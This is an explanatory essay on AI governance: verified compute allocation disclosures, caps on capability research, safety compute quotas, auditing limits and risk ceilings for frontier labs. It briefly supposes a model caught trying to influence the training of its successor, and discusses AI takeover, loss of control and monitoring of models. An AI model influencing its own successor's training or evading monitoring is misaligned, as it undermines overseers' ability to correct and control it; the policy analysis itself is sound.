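In November 2026 two members of the AI Futures Project explained how a lab could give the proof that OpenAI never did. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports of how a lab divides its compute, checked by an independent auditor. The process has five steps:

1. Log. The lab records every job on its chips, including who ran it, the type of chip, the hours, and the code or data. The log also links each research job to any AI agents it started. Some customers' contracts forbid the lab to keep their conversations, so for them it records only the quantity of text.
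2. Classify. Software and staff sort the jobs into serving customers, screening for misuse, capability research and non-capability research. They also estimate how much compute stood idle. A job that makes models more capable counts as capability research even if it makes them safer too.
3. Weight. The lab converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100.
4. Audit. An outside auditor checks the records and looks for compute that is missing from them.
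5. Publish. The lab reports the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with the method, the conversion rates, the likely error and anything the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random so that larger ones are more likely to appear.

Weighting chip hours by speed can greatly change safety's measured share. Suppose a lab uses 600,000 H100 hours for safety research and 400,000 hours on chips 2.5 times as fast for capability research. Safety gets 60% of the hours, but the faster chips do the work of a million H100 hours, so safety gets 37.5% of the compute.

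The random sample is likely to expose large errors but not small ones. If 10% of the non-capability compute was really for capability research, and readers could recognise it from the descriptions, a sample of 30 projects would include none of it 4% of the time. If the proportion was 2%, that would happen 54% of the time.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer version of the proposal on its website, recommends initially putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the value of the compute. The disclosures should therefore move as soon as possible to a place where false statements carry heavier liability, such as a company's financial filings.

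Larsen and Dean illustrate the idea with an invented lab, before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The lab also trains its models on some of what it produces for customers. That counts as capability work too, so the full capability share falls from 66% to 20%.

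Of the 45 points cut from capability research, 32 go to customers and only 7 to non-capability research. Even the 11% may not all be for safety, because the category can include minor product development. A cap on capability research therefore differs from a minimum for safety research. A lab could obey the cap by selling all the freed compute to customers, and it could meet the minimum by taking compute from customers without slowing capability research.

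Larsen and Dean mainly want to slow AI down. They estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting. The proposal appeared six weeks before its starting date, so any cap would almost certainly begin later.

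### Who should give up the compute

Gan models a lab that starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and compares the effects of taking extra safety compute from each source. In the model, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that beats the best human experts at nearly everything.

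The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses. If its share of the lab's compute falls from 50% to 40%, it keeps 80% of the compute it had. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.894, so research slows by about 11%. Research that would have taken 18 months then takes about 19.3. The delay is short because the lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

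Moving those ten percentage points to safety would triple its share, from 5% to 15%. Under the model's assumptions, half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half also grows with the square root of that compute, so tripling it speeds up safety learning by only 37%.

If the ten percentage points came from customers instead, their share of compute would fall from 45% to 35%. In the model, the value of their services is also proportional to the square root of compute, so they would lose about 12% of that value, but new capabilities would arrive on time.

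Whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much of capability research's compute customers could use once that research finishes. If they could use all of it, finishing late hurts them a lot, so it is better to take compute from them now. If they couldn't, delay hurts them little, and capability research should give up compute too. Gan puts the dividing line at the point where customers could use 63.5% of all compute afterwards. Setting aside more compute also strengthens the case for taking some from capability research, because each further chip is worth more to customers when they have less compute left.

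In the main comparison, customers can lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. A constant safety share of about 15%, taken entirely from customers' compute, cuts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from 75% to 58%. A share that starts above a third and tapers back to 5% cuts it to 51% for the same loss to customers. Early research is more effective because it reduces all the danger that follows, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and there are fewer chips. Letting the lab cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point at this level of customer loss.

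If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same kind of plan cuts it to 14%. In both cases, the plan roughly halves the accumulated danger. Halving the danger raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe to its square root. For a lab that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it rises from 25% to 50%. For a lab that starts at 25%, it rises from 75% to about 87%.

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. *How to pace the US frontier* describes its estimates as highly uncertain and gives the 75% risk, and the 40% risk under strict regulation, "for the sake of example". Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and used it to work out how effective safety research is. The model assumes that safety compute reduces danger, so its results can't show that it does. It also assumes a single lab that obeys the rules and a regulator that can see how the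 lab uses its compute.

The model is more useful for comparing plans, but even its results on timing depend on the standard version's assumption that what researchers learn from today's models is just as useful for controlling much more capable ones. If that is wrong, using a third of compute for safety at the start would produce a lot of knowledge that soon goes out of date. The AI Futures Project argues that time is more valuable late in the process, when the dangers are greater and AI can help with safety research. Nobody has good evidence on how well safety research carries over from one generation of models to the next, although a funder could pay for experiments that test it.

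The square-root rule also gives a rough check on the estimate of a one-year delay. Cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 15% would slow it by about half, which would stretch Gan's 18 months to about 27. That nine-month delay is close to a year, but the two estimates are hardly independent, since Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project.

### Meeting the quota without making AI safer

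A lab under pressure to raise its safety share could do so by describing its work differently. For example, a team that trains models to check their own answers can honestly call its work either safety research or capability research, and under a quota it will choose the label that helps the lab.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest that work should count as capability research when its classification is in doubt. They would rather include some harmless research by mistake than leave out research that speeds up AI development. They note that the simplest definition would count everything a lab does as capability research, but this would give the lab no reason to use its remaining compute for safety.

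Under a strict definition, reinforcement learning from human feedback would have counted as capability research, so a lab with a 15% cap would have had to fit it under that cap along with everything else that improves its models. That is acceptable if the aim is to slow AI down, but it is a poor way to support safety research, because some of the most valuable safety research also improves capabilities substantially.

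The AI Futures Project would make a lab publish whatever it does with its safety compute instead of trying to separate safety research from capability research. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its rivals. But a lab that has to publish its code will be reluctant to experiment on its best models, which most need study. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. Even with publication, a real safety discovery could still help everyone build more capable models.

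Spillover from safety research could undo much of a slowdown. In one of its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumed that safety research with 25% of compute would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5% into capability research. Under the 70/25/5 split, that would double the effective capability share from 5% to 10%. By the square-root rule, capability research would then go 41% faster than expected from the official 5% share.

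Gan finds that uncertainty about spillover, where safety research also helps build more capable models, matters more than uncertainty about how well safety research works. If there is no spillover, a regulator who has to fix the shares of compute in advance loses at most 0.15 percentage points of risk reduction at the standard budget. If spillover is possible, the loss can reach 5.9 points. A funder could help reduce this uncertainty by paying outsiders to record which published safety results later turn up in methods for building more capable models.

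Auditing has limits too. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when labs would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six points of total compute, a lab that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, and its research would be about 18% faster than it should be. That error would also be more than half of the 11% that the invented lab gives to non-capability research. So such an audit could confirm a big cut in capability research, but not a rise in a lab's safety share from 5% to 8%.

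A lab can also use the compute in good faith and learn very little. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 11% of compute would cost $1.1 billion a quarter, or about $11 million for each member of a 100-person safety team. Some experiments could use that much, and AI agents could run many more of them. But a team with chips to use up by the end of the quarter will be tempted to repeat large experiments instead of designing better ones. Starting with a low minimum gives a lab time to hire people. The AI Futures Project would also let labs meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety groups, which have too little compute for their researchers.

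### Labs outside the rule

A lender that imposes a safety share on one lab may only help that lab's rivals. Audited disclosures could reduce this problem by letting a lab promise to limit its capability research for as long as its competitors' reports showed that they were doing the same. OpenAI's pledge did not give its rivals a way to check whether it was complying.

American labs would still face competitors abroad. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese labs are about four to eight months behind and would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped improving their models. Parrack is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would let the American lab do research about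 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models.

Cutting the hypothetical lab's share from 64% to 19% would erase nearly all of that advantage. The cut divides its compute for capability research by 3.4, so a Chinese lab that still used 64% of its smaller total would do research almost as fast. With a 15% cap, the American lab would be about 10% slower. On these figures, the American lead would shrink gradually rather than disappear.

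Parrack assumes that export controls will keep working and that China won't pool its compute in one project. Parrack also assumes that slowing down is worth doing for safety, and asks only whether the United States is in a position to do it. But Parrack points out that racing causes delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to.

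Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns against delaying only large training runs. If researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, the lab accumulates unused improvements. It may then advance suddenly when it can train again, or a rival may steal the improvements first. A cap on all compute for capability research slows the improvements themselves.

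### Requiring safety instead of compute

A lab that reserves 5% of its compute for safety may be safer than one that reserves 20% if it chooses better projects and is more willing to delay a release. Critics of quotas conclude that a regulator should require the safety results it wants rather than a share of compute.

The AI Futures Project makes a version of this argument against its own proposal. Its ideal is a regime in which independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate each lab's risk, and the lab must keep that risk below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. If three labs each ran that risk, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months. The group accepts that this risk is enormous compared with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but doubts that labs could easily keep to even this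 level.

A risk ceiling would give labs credit for precautions that don't count toward a compute quota. If a lab caught a model trying to influence the training of its successor, the ceiling would give the lab a reason to withdraw the model immediately, whereas a quota would let the lab keep using it as long as the required share of compute went to safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training and added new monitoring. Monitoring isn't research, so it wouldn't count toward a research quota, but an assessor could count it in full under a risk ceiling. The 20% overhead is unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised in 2023.

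The main reply is that nobody can measure such a risk well. An assessor can count chip-hours to within a few percentage points, but two honest experts could put the same lab's monthly risk at 0.1% and 5%. Labs would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is harder to abuse because it applies the same percentage to everyone. Waiting for accidents would give better data, but it wouldn't help prevent a disaster that can happen only once. A monthly risk ceiling may also lead labs to neglect research that takes years to produce results, and the need to support such research is one of the better arguments for reserving compute.

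Some proposals fall between the two. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, IFP, an American think tank, proposes danger thresholds for research that AI systems carry out themselves. Labs would have incentives to move resources to other uses only after crossing a threshold. This avoids slowing useful research too early, but somebody has to notice the crossing in time. Another option is to let labs use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to help with AI research. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather restrict labs' internal use of new models than move compute. elifland and romeo (2026) replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that compute caps seem about as good or slightly better, and that they would ideally combine the two. The cap slows research immediately, while the delay in using new models has more effect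 later.

Risk is hard to measure, which favours input rules for now, as long as the required share starts low and the lab has to show what the compute achieved. Outcome rules are already practical for narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a test system. Lifland argues that nearly all of these rules need verified disclosures. An assessor who approves a lab's monitoring has to know that the lab isn't running unmonitored models on uncounted machines.
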